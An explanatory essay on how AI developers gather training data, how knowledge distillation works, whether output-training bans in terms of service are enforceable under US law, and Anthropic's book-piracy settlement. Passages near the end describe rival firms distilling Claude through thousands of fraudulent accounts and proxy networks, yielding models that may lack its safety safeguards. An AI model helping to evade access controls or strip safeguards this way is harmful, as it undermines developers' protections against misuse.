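# What AI developers take and what they refuse: training data, distillation bans and access for evaluators

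## What AI developers take and what they forbid

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the text. The best-known developers are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They gathered much of their training text without asking the people who wrote it, and they argue that the law allows this. They also sell access to their models on terms that forbid customers from using the answers to train a competing model.

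These two positions came into public conflict in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. Critics replied that OpenAI was complaining about methods it used itself. Whether the critics were right depends partly on how developers collect training data and partly on what a rival can learn from a model by buying its answers.

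### Gathering the data

Much of the training data comes from the web. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described multi-trillion-word collections of text scraped from the internet and other sources. Companies now publish outlines of the data they use because the European Union and California require it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

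Developers get web pages by downloading Common Crawl, a public archive that anyone may use, and by running their own crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically and in bulk. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, supplied pages for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI names GPTBot as the crawler for its model GPT-6 Astra.

Developers also collect books, licensed archives and customers' conversations. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts", datasets licensed from rightsholders and private datasets from other suppliers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic also downloaded hundreds of thousands of pirated books for earlier work and paid about $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that copyright may protect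 some of its data.

Anthropic says it trains on chats where the user has allowed it. Users had to opt in until September 2025, but since then their chats have been included unless they opt out (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

These disclosures are far from a full inventory of the training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the European summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template asks for them. AIAL's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. The French developer Pleias earned an A+ on both, so the template does not prevent fuller disclosure.

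### Selling access, and distillation

Customers use a finished model either through a chat page, usually by subscription, or through a paid API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send it requests. The developer keeps the model's parameters on machines it controls, so customers do not get a copy of the model, however many answers they buy.

A model's answers are still worth having because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small one that took less computation to run. They observed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of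 a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A student that learns these relative probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises that it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

To bring out the small probabilities, the three researchers softened them. A model gives each possible output $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

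$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that unlikely outputs get a larger share. The student then trains against a loss, a number that measures its error and that training pushes down. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(y, P^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

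KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The second term is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer $y$ too little probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much smaller weight on the correct answer than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal by roughly that factor.

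Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that only three words could follow. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 | Target from the teacher's text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 70% | 44% | 40% | 100% |
| Sydney | 9% | 22% | 44% | 40% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 1% | 7% | 11% | 20% | 0% |

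With $T = 2$ the divergence between teacher and student is about 0.19, and multiplying by $T^2$ gives 0.77. The penalty on the correct answer is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.81. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the total loss is 0.78. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower this loss, which makes the student more likely to answer "Canberra" and teaches it that "Sydney" is a much more natural mistake than "Melbourne". For a full passage the developer repeats the calculation at every token.

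The original experiments show how much a small network can learn from a large one's probabilities. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

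An outsider usually cannot do this with a commercial model, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities and the API returns text. Quanta Magazine made the same point when discussing DeepSeek, but added that a student could still learn a good deal by asking the teacher questions and training on the replies. Researchers call this black-box distillation. The distiller writes a large set of prompts, buys the teacher's answer to each, and trains the student to reproduce the answers. *SODA* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as simply prompts paired with the teacher's responses.

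In the Australian example, the customer receives only the word "Canberra". The target is now the last column of the table, 100% for Canberra and zero for both other words, as if Sydney and Melbourne were equally poor guesses. Van Duijn and colleagues show that the distillation loss then becomes the ordinary loss for training on text, which here is 0.81. A customer who sent the same prompt a thousand times would see "Sydney" about ninety times and could estimate the proportions, but would pay for every answer. It usually makes more sense to ask for longer answers. A paragraph on how Canberra was chosen over Sydney and Melbourne gives the student far more to imitate than one word does, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem gives it even more.

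That is why developers often hide the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI hid it in o1, its 2024 reasoning model. Beatrice Nolan (2025), reporting on the DeepSeek affair for *Fortune*, noted that o1's visible answers might still be enough to train a rival because they are laid out step by step.

Developers commonly distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese companies of copying Claude, Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method and wrote that leading developers "routinely distill their own models". Smaller companies use it constantly too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how language models are trained, called it an industry standard in Interconnects' *The distillation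 panic*. The dispute is therefore over who may distil whose models.

### The charge of inconsistency

Within days of R1's release, the computer scientist Nick Vincent noted in Data Leverage's *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had terms barring customers from extracting data by program and from using outputs to compete. None of the three had published a full account of its own training inputs, and documents unsealed in a case against Meta suggested that major developers' inputs included pirated material. Vincent asked whether it was not "a little bit inconsistent" to claim a right to train on anything within reach while denying competitors the same right over model outputs. He was not surprised, since this served the companies' interests. But he compared a developer that tried to enforce its terms to a lone driver in the carpool lane attempting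 a citizen's arrest of another lone driver, and thought the inconsistency would make enforcement hard.

Justin Sherman's *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, made the point more forcefully a month later. OpenAI had allegedly scraped *New York Times* articles, used the text of copyrighted books and transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Sherman wrote that some of this broke other companies' terms of service. He granted that theft of American companies' intellectual property was a real problem and that the evidence against DeepSeek was still uncertain. He objected to a company insisting on permission for the use of its own data while treating it as optional when using everyone else's.

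OpenAI replied briefly at the time that Chinese companies and others were constantly trying to distil leading American models, and that it had to work with the US government to protect those models. Anthropic gave a fuller answer in February 2026. It said the three Chinese companies had broken its terms of service, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and acquired abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It also said the models they built were unlikely to keep the safeguards that Anthropic puts into Claude against uses such as making biological weapons.

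The developers' complaint about fraud stands whatever one thinks of web scraping, because collecting an open page does not require anyone to lie about who they are. But the terms also forbid distillation by customers who use their own names, and the complaint does not apply to them. The safeguards argument has no real counterpart in a dispute over novels or news articles. The argument from cost works equally well against the developers, because a newspaper's archive also took decades of expense to produce and costs very little to crawl. OpenAI defends its own training as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. The law firm Winston & Strawn concluded that this defence makes it awkward for OpenAI to call DeepSeek's conduct intellectual property theft, and thought that remedies outside intellectual property law looked more promising.

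### Five questions for comparing cases

"They did it too" is a weak argument until we know how similar the two acts were. Five questions show the important differences between them.

1. *Was the material public or behind an account?* Anthropic says that ClaudeBot collects pages that are freely available to anyone and does not enter password-protected ones. Claude's answers sit behind an account. The line blurs in practice, because users post model answers all over the open web, and Vincent thought DeepSeek might have picked some up there.

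2. *Did the taker agree to terms, or see a refusal?* An API customer has to accept a contract before the first request. A crawler accepts nothing, but the site's owner may have posted a refusal in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone and that they can ignore. In its training notice Anthropic says without qualification that ClaudeBot respects such signals. In the European summary it says that ClaudeBot does so "where appropriate".

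3. *Was expression or behaviour copied?* Copyright protects particular words and images. It does not protect facts, methods or skills. Developers lean on this distinction when they defend their training: Anthropic says its models identify general patterns and do not store text like a database. If that is a good defence against a novelist, a distiller can offer it to Anthropic, since Hinton and colleagues defined a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which is about as pure a case of behaviour as one could find. The method matters here. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained students on GPT-5's answers to 200,000 prompts. Students that simply learned to reproduce the answers shared more of the teacher's exact phrases. A different method rewarded the student for answers that a second model could not tell from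 the teacher's; it copied fewer phrases and scored better.

4. *Does the result compete with its source?* Academics distil commercial models all the time, and Toner reports that people in the field largely accept this so long as nobody builds a commercial rival. Writers and publishers can ask the same thing about a chatbot: does it answer questions that would otherwise have sent a reader to them?

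5. *Who can enforce a refusal?* A developer sees every request that reaches its servers. It can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and sue for breach of contract, although Nolan noted how hard it would be for OpenAI to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data. A site owner has much less to work with. It can block a crawler only if it knows the crawler's name, and AIAL found that some providers, among them the French company Mistral, do not give one. Once a page is in a training set, its author usually has no way to find out short of a lawsuit.

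## The contract clause against training on a model's outputs

The clause forbidding customers from training a rival model on a model's outputs varies more among developers than public debate suggests, and American courts may not enforce it.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individual ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which have their own version. Users own the output, because OpenAI assigns them its "right, title, and interest, if any". But they may not extract it programmatically or use it to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", which rules out training a competing model on it. OpenAI may train its own models on the same conversations unless the user opts out.

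Businesses and API customers accept a different agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI kept the ban but added a "Permitted Exception". A customer may use output to train models that classify or organise data, provided it does not distribute or sell them. It may also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models (train them further on chosen examples) through OpenAI's paid service. A shop could use GPT's answers to build a program that sorts customer complaints, but it could not sell the program to other shops. OpenAI promises not to train on these customers' content unless they agree, so this agreement is less one-sided than the consumer terms.

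Two studies describe the other companies' positions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, collects clauses from 2023 and 2024. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), by Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, examines consumer terms as they stood on 6 November 2025.

| Developer, service and date | What the customer may not do with outputs | Who owns the output | Source |
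|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for individuals, January 2026 | Develop models that compete with OpenAI | The user | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, business and API, May 2025 | Develop competing models, except in-house classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning | The customer | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, consumer, May 2024 | Develop competing products or services, including by training models | The user, if they comply with the terms | Henderson and Lemley |
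| Google, Gemini API, May 2024 | Develop models that compete with Google's services | Google claims no ownership | Henderson and Lemley |
| Meta, Llama 2, July 2023 | Improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives | Not covered in the study | Henderson and Lemley |
| Meta, Llama 3.1, July 2024 | No ban, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" | Not covered in the study | Henderson and Lemley |
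| Mistral, Le Chat, November 2025 | Train models | The user | Pandit and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, chat service, November 2025 | No ban on training | The user | Pandit and colleagues |

Pandit and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google still had bans in their consumer terms in November 2025. The scope of these clauses has varied. OpenAI's covers models that compete with it. Anthropic's 2024 clause banned using Claude to "develop any products or services that supplant or compete with our Services", and went on to mention training any machine-learning model, which a reader could take to mean every model or only competing ones. Microsoft went further in July 2024 and barred customers from using its AI services to create, train or improve "any other AI service", competing or not.

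Meta moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 its licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. A year later the licence for Llama 3.1 dropped the ban and instead required credit in the new model's name. Llama models are open-weight, so anyone may download the parameters and run them on their own computers, where Meta cannot see what they do. Meta therefore gave up less than a company selling answers through an API would have. DeepSeek's terms are more permissive still, letting people use the output of its chat service for any purpose, including training other models.

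There is less evidence about xAI, which makes the Grok models. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that xAI's terms give more space than most to who owns the content a model generates, and that they require disputes to be heard in Texas.

### What the studies of the terms found

Pandit and colleagues studied Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the European Union. Most of the researchers work at the Dublin lab that grades the European training-data summaries. They drew up 59 questions and answered them from 21 documents. Two people read each company's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements.

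Of the six services, all but DeepSeek banned consumers from training on outputs. All but Google stated that the company would train on users' inputs and outputs unless the user opted out. An earlier study had found such a provision in Google's privacy policy, though, which was not part of its terms. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation even after an opt-out if the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

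All six companies also made users solely responsible for what the model wrote, which the researchers thought made the training ban unfair. They argued that a user who must answer for a text should be free to use it in ways that do the company no economic harm. They also objected that the bans treated hobbyists like commercial rivals and paying customers like non-paying ones. They thought the companies' terms were potentially unfair under EU law, which treats a contract term as unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment.

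The argument is strongest for hobbyists, because the EU rules protect people acting outside their trade or profession. A company training a commercial model could hardly rely on them. The study's summary is also broader than some of the clauses it describes. OpenAI's current terms outside Europe, for instance, would let a hobbyist train a model that did not compete with OpenAI.

Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also from November 2025. They checked the other four companies' terms clause by clause against Anthropic's, which were the most extensive. The 15 headings in their summary cover matters such as weapons, child safety, fraud and platform abuse, but not training on outputs. The study is more useful for showing how hard the terms are to apply. Google's were spread over several documents, and the researchers found it difficult to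 tell which ones governed Gemini. They also found some clauses so vague that academics had to guess whether their work was allowed.

### Does the developer own the answers?

A company that sells software usually relies on copyright. If a customer breaks the licence, the permission to copy lapses and the company can sue for infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that an AI developer cannot do this, because it probably has no copyright in what its model writes.

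In March 2023 the US Copyright Office stated that it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A user may ask for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, but the machine determines the rhymes and the structure. If anyone has a claim to the output, it is a user who wrote an unusually creative prompt or substantially reworked the result. That explains the words "if any" in OpenAI's assignment, since OpenAI gives the user whatever rights it has and may have none.

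The model's weights (its parameters) are probably no better protected. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and copyright does not cover a method of operation. This weakens Meta's naming rule. Open-source licences work by withdrawing permission to copy from anyone who breaks the conditions, and that threat means little if copying needs no permission. Meta could still rely on contract against a person who clicked to accept its licence, but hardly against one who downloaded a copy reposted without the licence.

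A developer could also argue that the weights contain protected text it owns, though Henderson and Lemley thought this unlikely in practice. Authors and publishers suing developers make much the same argument, that a model holds copies of their works, and no developer would want to help them.

### Can a contract do what copyright does not?

That leaves the customer's agreement to the terms. Most US courts will hold a visitor to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them. ChatGPT links to its terms from its home screen, and Claude asks users to accept its terms before they open an account, so a developer can usually show that a customer agreed.

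The harder problem is that the clause relies on state contract law, which federal copyright law can override. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, any state-law right equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, a company could use its contracts to monopolize material that Congress had left free. Courts usually ask whether the state-law claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. American appeals courts disagree on whether a customer's agreement to the contract is enough.

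*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for the developers. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and a buyer sold access to the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that the two rights are not equivalent because copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who make it. A developer could make the same argument about a customer who agreed not to train a rival model on its outputs.

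The federal appeals court in New York ruled differently in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected the claim, holding that it was an attempt to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley called this "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation", since a developer also wants to control copies of text it does not own.

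In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data in federal trial court in San Francisco for collecting and selling public posts from its site. X claimed breach of its terms, among other things. Judge William Alsup set aside the question of equivalence and asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test known as conflict preemption. He found that it would. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to exclude others from using them. Its terms would have prevented Bright Data from arguing fair use and restricted material that copyright does not protect, such as user names and counts of likes. Alsup concluded that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system".

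Henderson and Lemley think the output clause fails on each of these points. It gives the developer control over text that it does not own and has told users belongs to them. It also denies a rival the fair use defence that developers rely on when they train on other people's work. They expected the ban on competing models to be the restriction in AI companies' terms least likely to survive. They thought rules against impersonation or election interference had a better chance, because those rules concern harm to other people more than copying.

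The comparison with Bright Data is weaker than they make it. Anyone with a browser could read X's posts, while API answers go to one customer with a paid account. Alsup said the case did not involve an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. A large company that negotiates an order for API access looks more like such a party than an ordinary user of X does, although most API customers accept standard terms. Even courts that are strict about preemption have tended to enforce promises to pay, so a developer could argue that the ban is part of what the customer gave in return for the service. The customer could reply that its payment covers the answers, and that a promise not to copy or learn from them is a separate restriction.

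A developer can also cite the litigation between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a data company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld an injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Henderson and Lemley accept that some AI terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*.

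The outcome may depend on where a case is heard. OpenAI's terms choose California law and the courts of San Francisco, where Alsup's ruling is persuasive but does not bind other judges. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted the federal appeals court that covers California among those following *ProCD*, but by 2024 Henderson and Lemley thought it might be moving away from that decision. OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, with an exception for court orders to stop unauthorised use of its services. OpenAI could seek such an order from a judge, but an arbitrator would normally decide a claim for damages, and that decision would set no precedent.

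### Why developers may hesitate to sue

Developers had done little to test the clause by the end of 2024. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or an injunction under the clause. Possible cases included the GPT4All project and Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers openly trained on answers they had collected from an OpenAI model.

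The two writers suggested an explanation that matters for the charge of inconsistency. If a developer persuades a court that copyright law doesn't override website terms, every site whose terms forbid scraping could use the ruling against developers, even if training is fair use. If the developer loses, its own output clause is weaker, but so are the terms of the sites it scrapes. A company that scrapes a lot of web data may therefore be better off if it loses. They thought this might also be why YouTube, which Google owns, had not sued the companies reported to be scraping it.

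Anthropic's public accusation of February 2026 rested partly on its contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), the company named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot and counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation did not test whether the terms are enforceable.

A lawsuit between two legal-research companies raises a similar issue, though it doesn't involve distillation. Fastcase (2025) sued Alexi, a Canadian company that sells AI legal research, in federal court in Washington in November 2025 for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and trademark infringement. Alexi had licensed Fastcase's database of court decisions, and Fastcase says Alexi used it in ways the licence didn't allow. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it using the data as source material for its AI product, according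 to *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* by the American law firm Proskauer. In June 2026 Fastcase asked the judge to decide part of the case without a trial (Law360, *AI Company’s Violations Of Data Use Contract Clear, Legal Research Firm Says*, 2026).

The dispute resembles distillation in that a competitor took material under a contract and used it to build an AI product, and the court decisions are in the public domain. But the two companies had a specific licence, the kind of contract that Alsup distinguished from X's mass terms. A win for Fastcase would therefore help a developer more against a large customer with a negotiated agreement than against the general public.

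### Trade secrets and computer-access law

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret, but it does not stop people from working out the secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Federal law expressly says that such reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret, and state law takes the same position. A distiller studies answers that it bought and, as Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* observes, does not need to steal the weights or break into a server.

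Developers try to close this gap by contract. OpenAI's terms ban reverse engineering, including "model extraction or stealing attacks", except where the law forbids such a restriction. Courts disagree about whether it does. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a contract term against decompiling software, which means translating a finished program back into readable code. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a different appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering. It is also unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, since the student learns to behave like the teacher without revealing how the teacher works.

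Lying to get access can weaken a reverse-engineering defence, because the federal trade secrets statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret. If Anthropic is right that its rivals used thousands of fraudulent accounts, it has a better answer to that defence than it would have against a customer who used a real name. It would still have to show that the rivals obtained a secret. That would be easier to show for a hidden reasoning trace than for an ordinary answer, which the customer owns and may publish.

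The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or "exceed authorized access". For years some courts applied it to visitors who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a paying customer who trains a rival model on the outputs breaches the contract without violating the Act.

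Henderson and Lemley concluded that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would rarely help a developer. It might help against a distiller that returns under false names after the developer has banned it, because that distiller looks more like the defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) than like an ordinary customer. In that case, the Ninth Circuit found Power Ventures liable after it kept collecting data from Facebook, even though Facebook had told it to stop and had tried to block it.

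### Is the ban itself anticompetitive?

A company may normally choose its customers, and American courts rarely force it to serve a rival. hiQ argued that LinkedIn was shutting it out of an essential facility, meaning something competitors must have and cannot reasonably duplicate, but the trial court rejected the claim. A distiller would face the same difficulty, because several companies sell access to strong models and DeepSeek lets people train on its answers.

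Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer is in a weaker position when it sells to the public but makes customers promise not to compete, because courts look harder at such conditions than at a plain refusal to sell. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge allowed a lawsuit to continue alleging that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that signed non-competition agreements. Those agreements are quite similar to the output clause, although the ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. They also cite *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), in which a software company lost because its licence barred a customer from competing for 99 years. *Lasercomb* is less useful to a distiller because it limits what copyright owners can do, and developers probably have no copyright to misuse.

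OpenAI can reply that its clause bars customers only from using its output to build competing products. They can still compete by writing their own training data, hiring people to write it or distilling a model whose licence allows it. Anthropic's 2024 wording would be harder to defend this way because it barred the use of Claude to develop any competing product, so a rival could not even use Claude to help write its software.

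The alternatives are less useful if the best models all come with the same ban. Lilian Edwards and colleagues, quoted by Pandit and colleagues, raised the possibility of "a de facto cartel" imposing the terms most favourable to a few powerful companies. Similar clauses do not prove that the companies agreed on them, and each has its own reason to want one. Either way, a newcomer may buy answers from every leading American developer but may not use any of them to catch up, while those developers are free to distil their own models. Whether this violates antitrust law would depend on each company's market power and the ban's effect on competition, neither of which a court has to consider when it only interprets the clause.

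### Three firms and one model

To illustrate how far the contract reaches, suppose three American firms each want to use solutions written by an OpenAI model to train a chatbot that teaches mathematics.

Alder opens an API account, accepts the business agreement, buys 200,000 worked solutions for $50,000 and starts selling its chatbot. It agreed to the clause, and the exception for in-house classifiers does not cover a chatbot that writes text for paying customers. Alder could argue that a mathematics tutor does not compete with OpenAI, but people already use ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI can suspend the account and claim lost profits, because the agreement lifts its usual bar on such claims when a customer breaks the usage restrictions. The agreement still caps Alder's total liability at the $50,000 it paid in the previous twelve months, unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct,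 and a planned distillation could well count as wilful. Alder's best defences are preemption and competition law, and preemption would probably fail in a court that follows *ProCD*.

Birch buys transcripts from a private school that used the same API to prepare lessons. The school owns its output, and Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally do not stop customers from sharing it. Birch has no contract with OpenAI about the data, so the clause does not bind it. Opening its own OpenAI account would probably not change this, because the agreement defines a customer's output as the response to that customer's own input. OpenAI also states that responses generated for other users are not the "Customer's Output".

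OpenAI might have a claim against the school if the school had arranged the sale to help Birch get round the ban. It could also accuse Birch of persuading the school to break its contract, a tort known as interference. Henderson and Lemley doubted that either claim would work well, because they thought a customer who ran queries for a third party would probably not breach the terms and copyright law would often preempt the tort claim. OpenAI's case would be slightly stronger if the transcripts came from a ChatGPT account, because its current consumer terms forbid users to help anyone reverse engineer its models.

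Cedar has no account and makes no deal with anyone. It scrapes ChatGPT solutions that users have posted on a public forum. OpenAI has no contract with Cedar, owns no copyright in the answers and cannot see the scraping. The forum's terms may forbid scraping, but a firm that never logs in can cite *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a federal court rejected Meta's contract claim over public Facebook and Instagram pages because Bright Data could reach them without an account. Some of the posts will contain the users' own writing, which copyright does protect. Cedar would argue that its use of that writing is fair use, as OpenAI does for the pages its crawler collects.

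Cedar's legal position is the safest of the three, but its data is the worst. It cannot choose the questions, it gets whatever answers people posted, good and bad, and it may not know which model wrote them. Alder can request 200,000 solutions on the topics where its chatbot is weak. The clause is useful to developers because it binds the firm that can learn the most from the model, even though everyone else can ignore it.

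## Anthropic: a settlement over pirated books and accusations of copying

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Five months later it accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. Both disputes were more about how a company got its material than about the training that followed.

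### The lawsuit over books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, according to IP Update, a legal news site. It had also bought print books, removed the bindings and scanned every page into searchable files. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, puts the number of scanned books in the millions. Anthropic wanted a permanent library of "all the books in the world", and it trained models on books from that library.

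Judge William Alsup, who had ruled against X in the Bright Data case the year before, decided in June 2025 which of these copies were fair use. Under US law, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup analysed the copies made for training separately from those kept in the library.

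Alsup found that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic put the books to a new purpose. Books are expressive works, which counted against Anthropic, but IPWatchdog (2025) reports that he accepted the copying of whole books because the new purpose required it. He also approved the scanning because Anthropic had only replaced its own print copies with more convenient digital ones, according to a summary quoted in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025).

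Anthropic said it had downloaded the pirated library to train models, but it kept the files even after deciding never to train on them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Alsup called piracy of books that were otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company trained on the copies immediately and then deleted them. He added that he did not need that rule to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept the files. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a developer infringes copyright if it pirates a book, trains on it and deletes it.

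Anthropic now faced a trial over the pirated copies, and Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other owners as a class. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum per work without proving a loss, and the notice to class members gave a range of $200 to $150,000. The two sides eventually listed 482,460 works. Damages would have been about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class but signed settlement terms in August 2025, before the court answered.

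A different judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) estimates the payment at about $3,000 a work, before fees and costs. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived in time, covering 1,802 works.

Class members gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past use of their books as inputs. They kept their claims about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The list left out books without a timely US copyright registration, and their owners received nothing but can still sue. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It can keep the scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*.

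Some objectors also wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books, or deletion of the models. The court held that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that no part of the two pirated collections in the case, LibGen and PiLiMi, was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. This statement does not cover models that were never released commercially. Alsup's remark that Anthropic had decided not to train on the pirated copies "ever again" implies that it had done so before.

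Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027 (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)). The first payments to owners, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026 (Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website). Two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the lawyers' fees (Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). Graeber told NPR that he was proud of getting a meaningful sum out of Anthropic but hesitated to call the result an outright win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026)). Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's finding that training was fair use, and that finding does not bind other judges.

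### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had evaded the ban through proxy services, which resell access to American models through large numbers of fake accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

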